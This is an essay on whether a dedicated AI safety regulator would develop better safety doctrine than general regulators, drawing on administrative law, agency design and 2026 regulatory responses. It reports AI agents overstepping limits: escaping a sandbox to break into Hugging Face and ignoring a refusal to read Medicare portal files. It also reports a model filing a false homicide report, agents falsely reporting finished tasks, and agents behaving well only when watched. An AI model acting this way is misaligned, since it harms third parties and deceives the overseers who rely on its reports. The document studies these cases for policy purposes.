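# Whether a dedicated AI safety regulator would develop safety doctrine better than general regulators

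## What safety doctrine is and what a dedicated regulator would be

Most countries have public bodies that regulate dangerous things, such as reactors, aircraft, medicines and factory machinery. Legislators create these bodies, give them a broad goal, and leave officials to work out what it requires in each case. Until January 2025, the stated mission of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, was to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety" (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*). Those words don't specify how many backup pumps a reactor needs, so officials have to settle the number, explain it, and decide whether the explanation still holds for the next reactor.

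People who want AI regulated disagree about who should do it. Some want a new body that deals only with AI safety. Others would leave the work to existing authorities for consumer protection, personal data, finance or workplace safety. They disagree partly about which arrangement would produce better safety doctrine, meaning the tests, thresholds, burdens of proof and precedents that a regulator applies from case to case to decide what is safe enough.

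Doctrine in this sense is different from a statute, a technical standard or a single decision. A statute fixes the regulator's mandate (its goals and powers) but seldom the answer in a particular case. With a good technical standard, two laboratories can run the same test on an AI model and get comparable scores, but somebody still has to decide what score is good enough and who has to prove it. A single decision binds only the company that asked for it, but it becomes part of the doctrine when officials treat the reasons behind it as a guide to the next case.

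### How doctrine grows out of cases

Suppose a legislature forbids developers to release an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) unless the risk of serious harm is "acceptably low". Developers must apply to a regulator before release. One developer applies to give its agent open internet access, so that it can send email, buy things and run code on rented servers. The legislators never considered what evidence the developer must produce for this. The application contains good results from tests in a sandbox, a computer sealed off from outside networks.

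The regulator has to approve or refuse the application. Suppose it refuses because an agent's behaviour in a sandbox is weak evidence of its behaviour elsewhere, and says the developer should first run a trial on the real internet with staff ready to stop the agent. A month later a second developer applies, with an agent that can reach only ten travel-booking websites. The officials might conclude that a developer can copy ten known websites faithfully into a sandbox, and approve the application on sandbox evidence alone. They would then have a general test, though neither applicant asked for one, that sandbox results are enough if the developer can reproduce the agent's surroundings and not otherwise.

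The question the second developer faced depended on the reason the officials gave the first time. If they had refused because the first developer couldn't switch the agent off quickly, the second developer would have faced a question about off switches.

Deacon (2024), in *Chenery II Revisited*, argues that US agencies can't avoid making policy when they decide cases. They have a legal duty to decide the cases before them, and they must give reasons and either follow their earlier decisions or explain why they are departing from them. Deacon takes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer the point that a reason is usually broader than the decision it supports. Each decision therefore commits the agency to something about cases it hasn't seen yet.

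Adjudication means deciding a particular party's case, whether it is a dispute or a licence application. After twenty decisions on internet access, the regulator may want to write down its tests. It can issue guidance, which tells developers how officials expect to decide but isn't legally binding. Or it can adopt a general rule with legal force. This is called rulemaking, and in the United States it usually involves publishing a draft and responding to public comments. Many agencies can use both adjudication and rulemaking. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition authority, can write a regulation that defines an unfair practice, or it can condemn one company's conduct and so warn everyone else.

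Sometimes legislators choose the form themselves. Lawson and Postell (2023) give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which can set pollution standards only by rule, and of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which can impose sanctions only by orders in individual cases. Where an agency can choose, it faces a trade-off. A rule gives everyone a clear answer in advance, as the administrative law text on Open Casebook explains, while adjudication lets officials deal with problems they didn't foresee. Adjudication also makes it easier to change policy. According to Deacon, an agency can depart from a precedent in the next case if it justifies the change, but it can't use an individual case to depart from its own regulation.

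Courts become involved when a disappointed applicant sues. The case behind Deacon's title went through the whole cycle. In the 1930s Congress had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to decide whether the reorganisation plans of certain utility companies were "fair and equitable". While one company was preparing its plan, insiders traded in its stock to keep control. The SEC refused to let them benefit, relying on duties that it thought earlier courts had imposed on managers. In 1943 the Supreme Court overturned the order because the SEC had misread those earlier cases. The SEC then ruled against the insiders again, but this time it based its doctrine on its own judgement of what the statute required, and in 1947 the Court upheld the decision.

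An obvious complaint is that this was unfair to the insiders, who learned of the prohibition only when the SEC applied it to them. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting in 1947, called this "administrative authoritarianism", and Lawson and Postell argue that the practice may be unconstitutional in some circumstances. Deacon replies that the SEC had to rule one way or the other, and that approving the plan would also have set a policy, one in the insiders' favour. That seems right, but it doesn't show that making policy case by case is better than rulemaking, and Deacon accepts that rulemaking may often be better.

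A regulator might try to spare the first developer by announcing a new test for future applicants only, but this is risky in the United States. In 1966, the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, announced that employers must supply a list of workers' names and addresses, but it didn't apply the requirement to the company in the case before it. Deacon recounts that three years later, a majority of Supreme Court justices concluded that a policy applying only to future cases had to be made through rulemaking, although a slightly different majority still upheld the board's order against a later employer.

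All of this assumes a regulator with cases to decide. MacCarthy (2023), in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, observed that the AI Board the EU was then planning appeared to be entirely advisory, whereas the Brookings scholar Anton Korinek and others wanted an AI agency with its own enforcement powers. An advisory board can write very good guidance, but it never has to refuse anyone, so it never has to defend a refusal in court.

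### Four tests of good doctrine

To ask whether one regulator would develop doctrine "better" than another, one needs some idea of what good doctrine is. Four tests cover most of what people seem to care about:

- Consistency: officials decide like cases alike. Two developers with equivalent agents get the same answer on internet access, whichever office opens the file.
- Accuracy: the rule reduces harm. If agents that went through a supervised trial break into other people's computers just as often as agents that didn't, the trial requirement fails this test, however evenly officials apply it.
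- Adaptability: the doctrine changes when the technology does. If newer agents behave well only while people are watching them, a supervised trial proves much less than it did, and the regulator needs to notice and ask for something else.
- Durability: the doctrine survives courts and elections. Developers and the public can then rely on it for longer than one government's term.

Accuracy matters most and is the hardest to observe. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how the design of agencies affects their work, points out that one can judge a central bank largely by inflation, while there is much less agreement on what counts as success for other regulators. Officials also tend to focus on the harms that are easier to see. The US workplace safety agency has traditionally spent far more time writing rules about accidents than about long-term health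 risks, because accidents are easier to identify. This problem is probably severe in AI safety, since the harms that worry people most are rare or haven't happened yet. Consistency is much easier to check from the outside, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a regulator that consistently applies a bad test repeats the same error in every case.

The tests also conflict. A formal rule on internet access would improve consistency and be harder for later officials to undo, but it would also be harder for them to adapt if agents changed. Deacon describes an American dispute over almost the same conflict. The NLRB wanted to change its position on whether certain employees counted as managers. An appeals court held that this required rulemaking, partly because companies and unions had long relied on the old position. In 1974 the Supreme Court disagreed and let the board reconsider its position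 in an individual case, though it said that heavier reliance, or fines for past conduct, might call for a different answer. American law therefore gives agencies considerable room to adapt, and the people who relied on the earlier doctrine bear some of the burden.

More recent rulings have made durability harder to predict. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice by which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That year it also reduced the range of claims that agencies may decide for themselves, particularly those involving civil penalties, though Deacon says nobody yet knows by how much. The hypothetical regulator might not be affected much, because refusing a licence isn't a fine. A regulator that built its doctrine mainly by fining developers after an accident would be in a weaker position.

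### Two choices inside the word "dedicated"

A dedicated regulator, in the sense used here, is a public body whose only subject is the safety of one technology. That definition combines two choices that legislators can make separately. They can give a regulator one technology or many, and they can give it safety as its only goal or as one goal among several. Real bodies exist for all four combinations:

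| | Safety alone | Safety among other goals |
|---|---|---|
| One technology | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | US Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor) |
| Many technologies | UK Health and Safety Executive (workplace safety across industries) | US Federal Trade Commission |

The two nuclear bodies differ in their goals. According to a history published by the NRC, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954 both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. Twenty years later, Congress created the NRC to regulate only. The NRC no longer fits its cell perfectly, because the mission statement it adopted in January 2025 partly restores promotion by committing it to "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology (NRC 2025). The FTC belongs in the opposite corner because it deals with mergers, price-fixing and scams in most of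 the economy, and treats safety as one consumer problem among others.

Keeping the two choices separate helps in interpreting the evidence. Comparing the NRC with the Atomic Energy Commission gives some evidence about goals, because both bodies dealt with the same technology. Comparing the NRC with the Health and Safety Executive gives evidence mostly about breadth, although the two also work in different countries under different law. The NRC and the FTC differ in both goals and breadth, so it is very hard to tell which of the two explains any difference in their results.

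"One technology" is also much less clear for AI than for reactors. A reactor stays on one fenced site, while the same language model may answer questions in a hospital, a bank and a school. According to MacCarthy, people who favour an AI agency mostly have general-purpose systems in mind. The agency's staff would need great skill in machine learning but not necessarily knowledge of particular businesses, and existing regulators would still handle uses in their own fields. Under that division, the dedicated regulator would decide whether an agent may have open internet access, and a financial regulator would decide whether a bank may let the agent approve loans. Many cases would not fall clearly to either regulator.

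MacCarthy proposes a *digital* regulator that would handle competition, privacy and harmful content across social media, search engines, online marketplaces, app stores and advertising technology. He doesn't think it should oversee general-purpose AI. In the table it would sit much closer to the FTC than to the NRC, even though many people would loosely call it a specialist technology regulator.

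### Breadth of tasks and distance from politicians

Carrigan and Poole call the breadth of the tasks that legislators give an agency its horizontal structure. Both choices in the table concern horizontal structure. Vertical structure is the agency's relationship with the politicians above it, including who can dismiss its leaders and who controls its budget. A dedicated AI regulator could be an office inside a ministry or a commission with fixed terms and its own income, so being dedicated doesn't make a regulator independent.

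Carrigan and Poole conclude from the research that every design has drawbacks. Staff with several missions may be unsure which comes first, and then they find it harder to respond consistently to similar situations. Splitting the missions between agencies leads them to share less information, duplicate work and fight over jurisdiction. Independence from politicians gives companies a more stable environment and encourages staff to build expertise, but it makes the agency less accountable to voters and may leave it more open to capture, where a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. Most of the evidence on agencies with several missions concerns those that regulate and also do something else, such as collecting revenue. The general regulators that might take on AI mostly run several regulatory programmes, and Carrigan and Poole describe the evidence on agencies of that type as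 relatively limited.

They also conclude that an agency's structure doesn't determine how well it performs. The US Minerals Management Service, for example, both oversaw offshore drilling and collected oil and gas revenue. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, many people blamed this combination of tasks, and the government broke up the agency. Carrigan's own research cast doubt on that diagnosis. The two branches had worked in relative isolation under separate directors, and before the spill would-be reformers had wanted to bring them closer together. The government had created the agency because two separate bodies had failed to coordinate, losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in revenue. So there were serious problems both when the tasks were separate and when they were combined, and much depended on how managers ran the agency.

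Even if countries with dedicated AI regulators developed better safety doctrine, the regulators might not be the cause. Countries with independent central banks tend to have lower inflation, but the low inflation often came before the independence. This suggests that a public already opposed to inflation may have produced both. Similarly, a country that took AI risks seriously enough to create a dedicated regulator might have developed careful doctrine without one.

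American law on vertical structure has changed since Carrigan and Poole wrote. They list protection from dismissal without good cause as the feature that people most often associate with independence. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will. It left open the possibility of protection only for agencies that exercise no executive power (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026). The same day, it ruled narrowly for a Federal Reserve director because the administration hadn't let her argue her case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). An AI regulator that licensed developers would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress probably couldn't protect its heads from dismissal at will. Congress could still let the agency fund itself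 from fees. Many of the scholars whom Carrigan and Poole review think self-funding matters more for independence than protection from dismissal. Some worry that an agency funded by the industry will be lenient with it, but Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence of this.

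## How existing authorities handle AI safety now

A dedicated AI regulator would have to do better than the authorities that already deal with AI alongside their other work. In Britain and the United States, those authorities have produced some safety doctrine on particular uses of AI but almost none on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). No regulator in either country decides whether a developer may release a frontier model. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, an early test of how existing authorities handle a new kind of danger.

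### The British patchwork

Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three of them gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. Ofcom regulates the communications sector, including online safety. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law across the economy, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law in Great Britain.

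In *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the transcript of a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing, witnesses from Ofcom and the ICO described their regulation as technology-neutral, meaning that the law covers an activity, such as processing personal data, whatever tool a company uses for it. Officials therefore don't have to wait for a new statute for each new technology, but they do have to work out how existing duties apply to it. William Malcolm of the ICO gave two examples. People have a right to have their data deleted, but it can't be deleted from a trained model, so somebody must decide which filters or blocks would be an acceptable substitute. The law also requires companies to use as little personal data as they can, but using less data sometimes makes a model more biased. The ICO has published guidance on bias, and a recent Act requires it to write a code on automated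 decisions.

Technology-neutral law still does not cover every AI product. The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, covers search services, pornography providers and platforms where users share content. It does not cover a chatbot outside these categories. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the committee three weeks later that the government was seeking powers to close this gap.

None of the three regulators can refuse approval to a new AI product. Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but Malcolm said it has no veto. At the second hearing, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a committee member asked Narayan which regulators could block a deployment. His main example was the legal conditions on automated decision-making, and he said that in most other areas regulators check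 compliance after release. A developer who wanted to give an agent open internet access would have no AI regulator in Britain to apply to, so no official would have to give a reason for approving or refusing it.

Narayan pointed instead to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. He thought its testing, combined with enforcement afterwards, was an appropriate starting position. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026) notes that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom called the joint work with the institute very helpful, because Ofcom has no powers over the models themselves. The institute can find that a model is dangerous and warn people, but it doesn't have to decide how much danger is too much, and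 safety doctrine comes from such decisions.

Complaints about money came mainly from the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. She described this as a 35% cut. Over the same period the EHRC had taken on extra work, such as gender pay gap reporting, and it expected only a small cost-of-living increase in the coming year. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC.

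Ofcom seemed much better resourced. It had about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Breeze said it had the resources to meet the challenge, though he found the pace of change difficult. Both bodies deal with AI as one subject among many, so a broad remit doesn't explain why only one of them struggles to hire engineers.

Computer Weekly reported that the regulators wanted a coordinating body instead of a single "super-regulator", but the witnesses were more tentative in the transcript. Breeze said that if a coordinating body existed, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson called the question a live debate and said the government should first fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work. Both answers probably deserve slightly less weight because officials rarely ask Parliament to give their work to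 another body. The committee later recommended a single statutory body.

Ofcom, the ICO and the competition and financial regulators already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which shares knowledge and recently collected evidence on AI agents. Ofcom and the ICO were also working together on Grok, the AI system on the social network X. Breeze thought four members was about right for the forum, partly because larger groups are harder to coordinate, but that size excludes most of the 13 regulators.

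### A test that a general regulator did write

Ofcom's work on age checks is an example of a general regulator making safety doctrine. The Online Safety Act requires more protection for children than for adults, so platforms need to know which users are children, and Ofcom had to decide what kind of check was good enough. Its guidance lists seven methods that are "capable of being highly effective", and companies may propose better ones.

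Officials can apply this threshold from one service to the next and revise it as the technology changes, which matters because Ofcom estimates that it regulates about 150,000 services under the Act. Breeze said many people had doubted that services would introduce age checks, because earlier attempts in other countries had failed, but pornography sites and some social media companies have now done so.

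It is less clear whether the test is accurate. Children can get around some checks with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Breeze replied that nobody has built an impregnable fence, and that most children who report seeing harmful content weren't looking for it. If he is right about that, an imperfect barrier could still prevent a lot of harm. He gave the committee no figures on how much harm the checks had prevented.

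### Consumer law and voluntary promises in the United States

The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, it has used this power against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. The FTC has therefore already derived something like a safety duty from a very broadly worded law, and it could try to do the same for AI agents.

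The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study that has no law enforcement purpose. In July 2024 it sent such orders to eight firms that claimed to use algorithms and personal data to set individual prices. According to the National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026), staff published research summaries in 2025, and the commission proposed an enforcement policy in August 2026 and sent questions to nine more companies in October. The proposed policy came about two years after the first questions, on a subject that is probably easier than frontier AI.

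Congress hasn't passed a statute on frontier AI safety. Several bills were pending in September 2026 (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*), and one of the main sponsors was still rewriting hers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The White House has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord that commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside audit and reviews by their boards. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

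A few days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that includes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He has argued that existing consumer protection and product liability law can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days, until early February 2027, to make recommendations.

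### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused it access to certain information, but the agent continued and read some internal files along with the public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

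Emails and text messages that the government released in November show how the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates:

- 19 June: the agent enters the portal.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past agent activity.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
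- 15 September: the agency confirms the weakness, grades the incident "low" in impact and takes the portal offline.
- 18 September: a briefing for the minister describes the breach as having no regulatory implications.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it.

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took 12 weeks to tell anyone in Australia, including about four weeks after it had recorded the incident. Another nine days passed inside the government. The breach was indeed minor judged by the files the agent read, but someone who worked on AI safety would probably have cared more that an agent with a harmless research task had ignored a refusal. When a member of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief said no, because the first effort had gone into handling a cyber incident.

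This is some evidence that generalists can treat an AI safety problem as a more familiar kind of problem. It isn't strong, because Services Australia was the victim of the breach, had its own system to repair, and wasn't responsible for regulating OpenAI.

The government set up a taskforce, and the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. The taskforce was supposed to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and the deputy prime minister said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. But the federal police later told a parliamentary inquiry into AI that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory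 AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports this and also says the agent broke no current law, though no court has tested that claim. A prosecution might have established whether a developer is guilty when its agent breaks into a system without being told to, and every later developer would have had to take the ruling into account.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a "rapid review" by several of its agencies. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Ministers also announced plans for a dedicated regulator. They kept the full review secret, apparently for national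 security reasons, so officials elsewhere can read its recommendations but not the reasoning behind them.

### The American investigations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. In late September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered it the most serious unexpected behaviour the company had seen, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also interacted with government websites in ways their developers hadn't intended. One Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

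The FTC began investigating during the summer and confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company and had not announced a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

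As the questions about marketing suggest, the FTC could call it deceptive for a company to tell customers that it tested its agents safely when it hadn't. That precedent would require developers to describe their safeguards honestly, but it wouldn't establish how well they must isolate an agent during a test. The FTC could address isolation more directly by calling poor isolation *unfair*, much as it did with poor data security. But it would then have to link the practice to consumer harm, and the immediate victim in the Hugging Face breach was another company.

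Ferguson has already hinted at a doctrine by suggesting that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the agents hack someone. He said that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions instead of acting on their own. That reasoning would fit an agent whose developer had told it to practise hacking, but it fits the Medicare breach much less well, because OpenAI had asked that agent to do research. Clayton stated a broader principle that would cover both cases: "If your product does that, you are responsible". Neither man was deciding a case when he spoke, so developers can't tell which version the government would defend in court.

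The Super Intelligence Force has also told AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, and said that this "is not optional". But RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* noted that the statement named no penalty for late reports. In mid-October Clayton was still saying that the group was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

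Outsiders moved faster in some respects. METR, a research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used to analyse incidents, published a report on the Hugging Face breach in August, about six weeks after it happened. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC then included METR in its own investigation. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, and Lau and colleagues list the disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects Democrats plan to examine in the new Congress. An evaluator or a Senate committee can find out what went wrong, but neither can issue a ruling that binds other developers. By the start of December, the existing authorities had therefore produced no binding rule on how to contain an agent or how soon to report a breach.

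### Missing powers or broad remits

Gaps in the authorities' remits may explain this better than the breadth of those remits. If the same agent had broken into a British portal that held only aggregate statistics, the ICO would have had little basis to act, because the agent wouldn't have reached personal data. The portal wouldn't have been one of the three kinds of service that Ofcom regulates under the Online Safety Act, and the EHRC would have had no discrimination to investigate. Breeze had told Parliament in February that nothing immediately came to mind that fell outside all three regulators' remits. This would have been a fairly clear example, though the police or another regulator might have found grounds to act. If no rule had emerged, the main reason would have been that Parliament hadn't given these regulators responsibility for the subject.

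Britain's AI Security Institute and Australia's AI Safety Institute both specialise in AI, but neither has made binding doctrine because neither has the power to. Ofcom has a very broad remit, and it wrote a usable test for age checks once it had a statutory duty to enforce. Legal powers look more important than specialisation here, although checking a user's age is a much easier problem than containing an agent. The comparison lacks a specialist body with legal powers, and the EU's AI Office is the nearest existing example.

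The FTC is the only authority in this account whose broad remit might be the problem, since it has real powers but hasn't yet produced a rule. It was also dealing with personalised pricing and apparently with Google's AI features in schools, and only two of its five seats were filled, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. A dedicated regulator wouldn't have had the other cases, but it could have had the same vacancies. The FTC took so long over pricing that it would be surprising if it had settled a harder question within five months of the Hugging Face breach.

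## Expertise: many AI cases in one place or knowledge of each industry

Regulators need expertise as well as legal powers. An official has to understand AI models to judge how likely an agent is to break out of a sandbox, and has to understand railways to judge how many cracked rails an automatic inspection system can miss before a railway becomes unsafe. Supporters of a dedicated AI regulator tend to think people who understand the models are scarce, so a government should gather them in one place. Opponents reply that safety depends mostly on the industry, and that existing agencies already know their industries.

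### What a government gains by pooling

Few people can test a frontier model, and governments struggle to pay them what companies do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, compared base salaries for technical specialists:

| Employer | Base salary (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000 to 175,000 |
| METR | 200,000 to 340,000 |
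| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000 to 422,000, with some roles above 724,000 |

The company figures come from salary websites, so they are rough, and they leave out shares.

The AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff, short of its goal of 140, and only two of its six units deal with the rules that apply to agents. METR, which focuses almost entirely on the risks from agents, had 30 staff. If eight regulators each wanted a team of that size, they would need 240 people, many of whom would run the same tests on the same models. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU and national governments are already competing for the same specialists. Regulators could also share computing power. The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while the EU's AI Act does not make clear how the AI Office will get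 the computing power it needs.

Putting the specialists in one body doesn't by itself make the jobs attractive. The AI Office pays the least of the bodies in the table because it must use the European Commission's salary grades. The British institute pays more although it belongs to an ordinary government department, and Ofcom has hired AI specialists despite its broad remit. A Brookings commentary, *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, calls for a specialised body with "appropriately compensated experts", but legislators would have to grant that pay separately.

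A dedicated regulator would also gain from seeing many cases. For example, a hospital's AI agent might tell staff it has sent referral letters when the mail server was down, a bank's agent might record an identity check that never ran, and a railway's agent might log a repair order that the ordering system had rejected. Three separate regulators would each see one odd failure and probably blame the company's set-up. Officials who saw all three might notice that the agents run on the same model, which reports tasks as finished when a tool has failed. They could ask the developer to fix the fault and require later applicants to test for it. They could use later reports to check whether the test was catching the fault, and change the test if it wasn't.

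### Forty incidents a year

A regulator that sees more incidents can better estimate how common a cause is. Suppose a country has 40 serious AI incidents a year and 30% of them share a cause, such as an AI system falsely reporting that it finished a task. Officials don't know the true share and have to estimate it from the incidents they see. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves their estimate from the true share. If the incidents are independent, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of incidents they see.

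If one body sees all 40 incidents, its estimate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/40), or about 7 percentage points. If eight bodies see five incidents each, each body's estimate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/5), or about 20 points.

The single body would usually count between 9 and 15 incidents with the shared cause. A regulator with five cases a year would see one such incident or none in more than half of all years, too few to suggest a pattern. In about one year in six, it would see three or more and might conclude that most AI incidents have this cause. It would need eight years to collect 40 cases, and by then developers would have replaced the models.

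Revising a rule takes even more evidence. Suppose a new testing requirement cuts the shared cause from 30% of incidents to 10%, and there are again 40 incidents the next year. For the single body, the standard error of the difference between the two years is about 9 points, so a fall of 20 points is probably real. For a regulator with five cases a year, the standard error is about 24 points, so it couldn't tell whether the rule had worked or the fall was due to chance.

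However, a duty to report incidents on a common form would recover most of the statistical gain without a merger. If the eight regulators send their incidents to a shared database, each can work from all 40 cases, and the standard error falls to 7 points. Even if three of them send nothing, the other 25 cases give a standard error of about 9 points, as long as the missing incidents aren't unusual.

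A database can't correct reports that misdescribe what happened. If officials recognise the shared cause only half the time, the database will put its share at around 15%, with a standard error of about 6 points. That estimate would look precise but be wrong, and more cases wouldn't correct it. The Medicare breach shows how this could happen, because the affected agency recorded it as a low-impact cyber incident. A small team of specialists who read every report and asked for the AI agent's logs would probably reduce this error. The team would need a right to see the logs, but not the power to license anyone.

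A database that relied on the EU's incident reports would record many harms but rather few of their causes. The AI Act requires companies to report and investigate serious incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it doesn't specifically require the providers of AI systems to report what their investigations found. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks more of those who develop the most capable models. The Act also requires a report only when the company can establish a causal link to the AI, which is often difficult with agents because a failure can come from the model, a tool or the settings.

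Pooling can also hide differences between industries. If the shared cause accounts for 50% of incidents in four industries and 10% in the other four, and the industries have equal numbers of incidents, the national figure is still 30%. That figure is wrong by 20 points for every industry, which is about as large as the chance error of a regulator with five cases. Pooling therefore helps more when the industries' problems come from the same source.

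### What a railway regulator knows

Opponents of a dedicated regulator think AI problems in different industries mostly have different causes. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued against a single regulator in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work* (The Hill, 2023). She wanted Congress to focus on "making every agency an AI agency". She wrote that the Federal Railroad Administration has expertise in railways that a new AI agency would lack.

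Suppose a model examines photographs of rails and misses one crack in 500. A machine learning specialist can measure that rate but can't say whether it is safe. That depends on how fast cracks grow, how heavy the trains are, how often a camera passes and whether another system would detect a broken rail, so the same rate could be excellent on one line and dangerous on another. Judging a model's errors in medicine and credit also takes knowledge of the field. A doctor knows whether a false alarm leads to a quick second test or to surgery, and a bank supervisor knows what happens to people when a model wrongly refuses them a loan.

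A 2023 essay for the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, accepts that AI has a common core of technical knowledge. But it argues that centralising judgements about which uses to regulate, and how, would bring little benefit, because an agency responsible for every use would have to relearn what dozens of agencies already know, until it became "a miniature version of all of government".

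Both sides would pool AI specialists, but they disagree about who should make the decisions. Montgomery also proposed a national AI centre that would advise agencies and help them maintain their expertise, without regulating anyone. According to MacCarthy, people who want an AI agency expect it to share its technical knowledge with other regulators in much the same way.

Montgomery's answer rests on her claim that AI's risk to society arises where the technology touches people. This was a reasonable description of tools built for one task. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, explains why. To build a face-matching system, for example, developers had to define a correct answer, collect labelled examples and measure errors, which also produced much of the evidence that a police regulator would need. Nobody trains a general-purpose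 model specifically to summarise witness statements, so its development doesn't produce that evidence. Its tendencies, such as giving fluent but unreliable explanations for its answers, carry over into every product that companies build on it, including products that look purpose-built.

Risks of use depend on where a model is used, while risks of the model exist before anyone has chosen a use. A missed crack is a risk of use, because the danger depends on the railway. Risks of the model include that it might be able to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, or that it might try to escape its developer's control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were part of their developer's internal tests. No hospital, bank or railway was using them, so no industry's regulator had a product to examine.

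Judging a model's dangerous capabilities still takes knowledge from outside machine learning. For instance, microbiologists have to assess whether its instructions for making a pathogen would work, and a dedicated regulator would have to hire them or borrow them from a health agency. The loss of human control over a model doesn't belong to any particular industry. General regulators can sometimes act against a whole model. Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT in 2023 until OpenAI had dealt with its demands, but those demands concerned privacy, the authority's own field.

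Industry regulators also tend to know little about the models. Gardhouse and colleagues find that companies that build products on someone else's model often lack the information needed to oversee it. A rail regulator could therefore question a railway and learn little about the model it uses. By contrast, under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable models send their test results to the AI Office.

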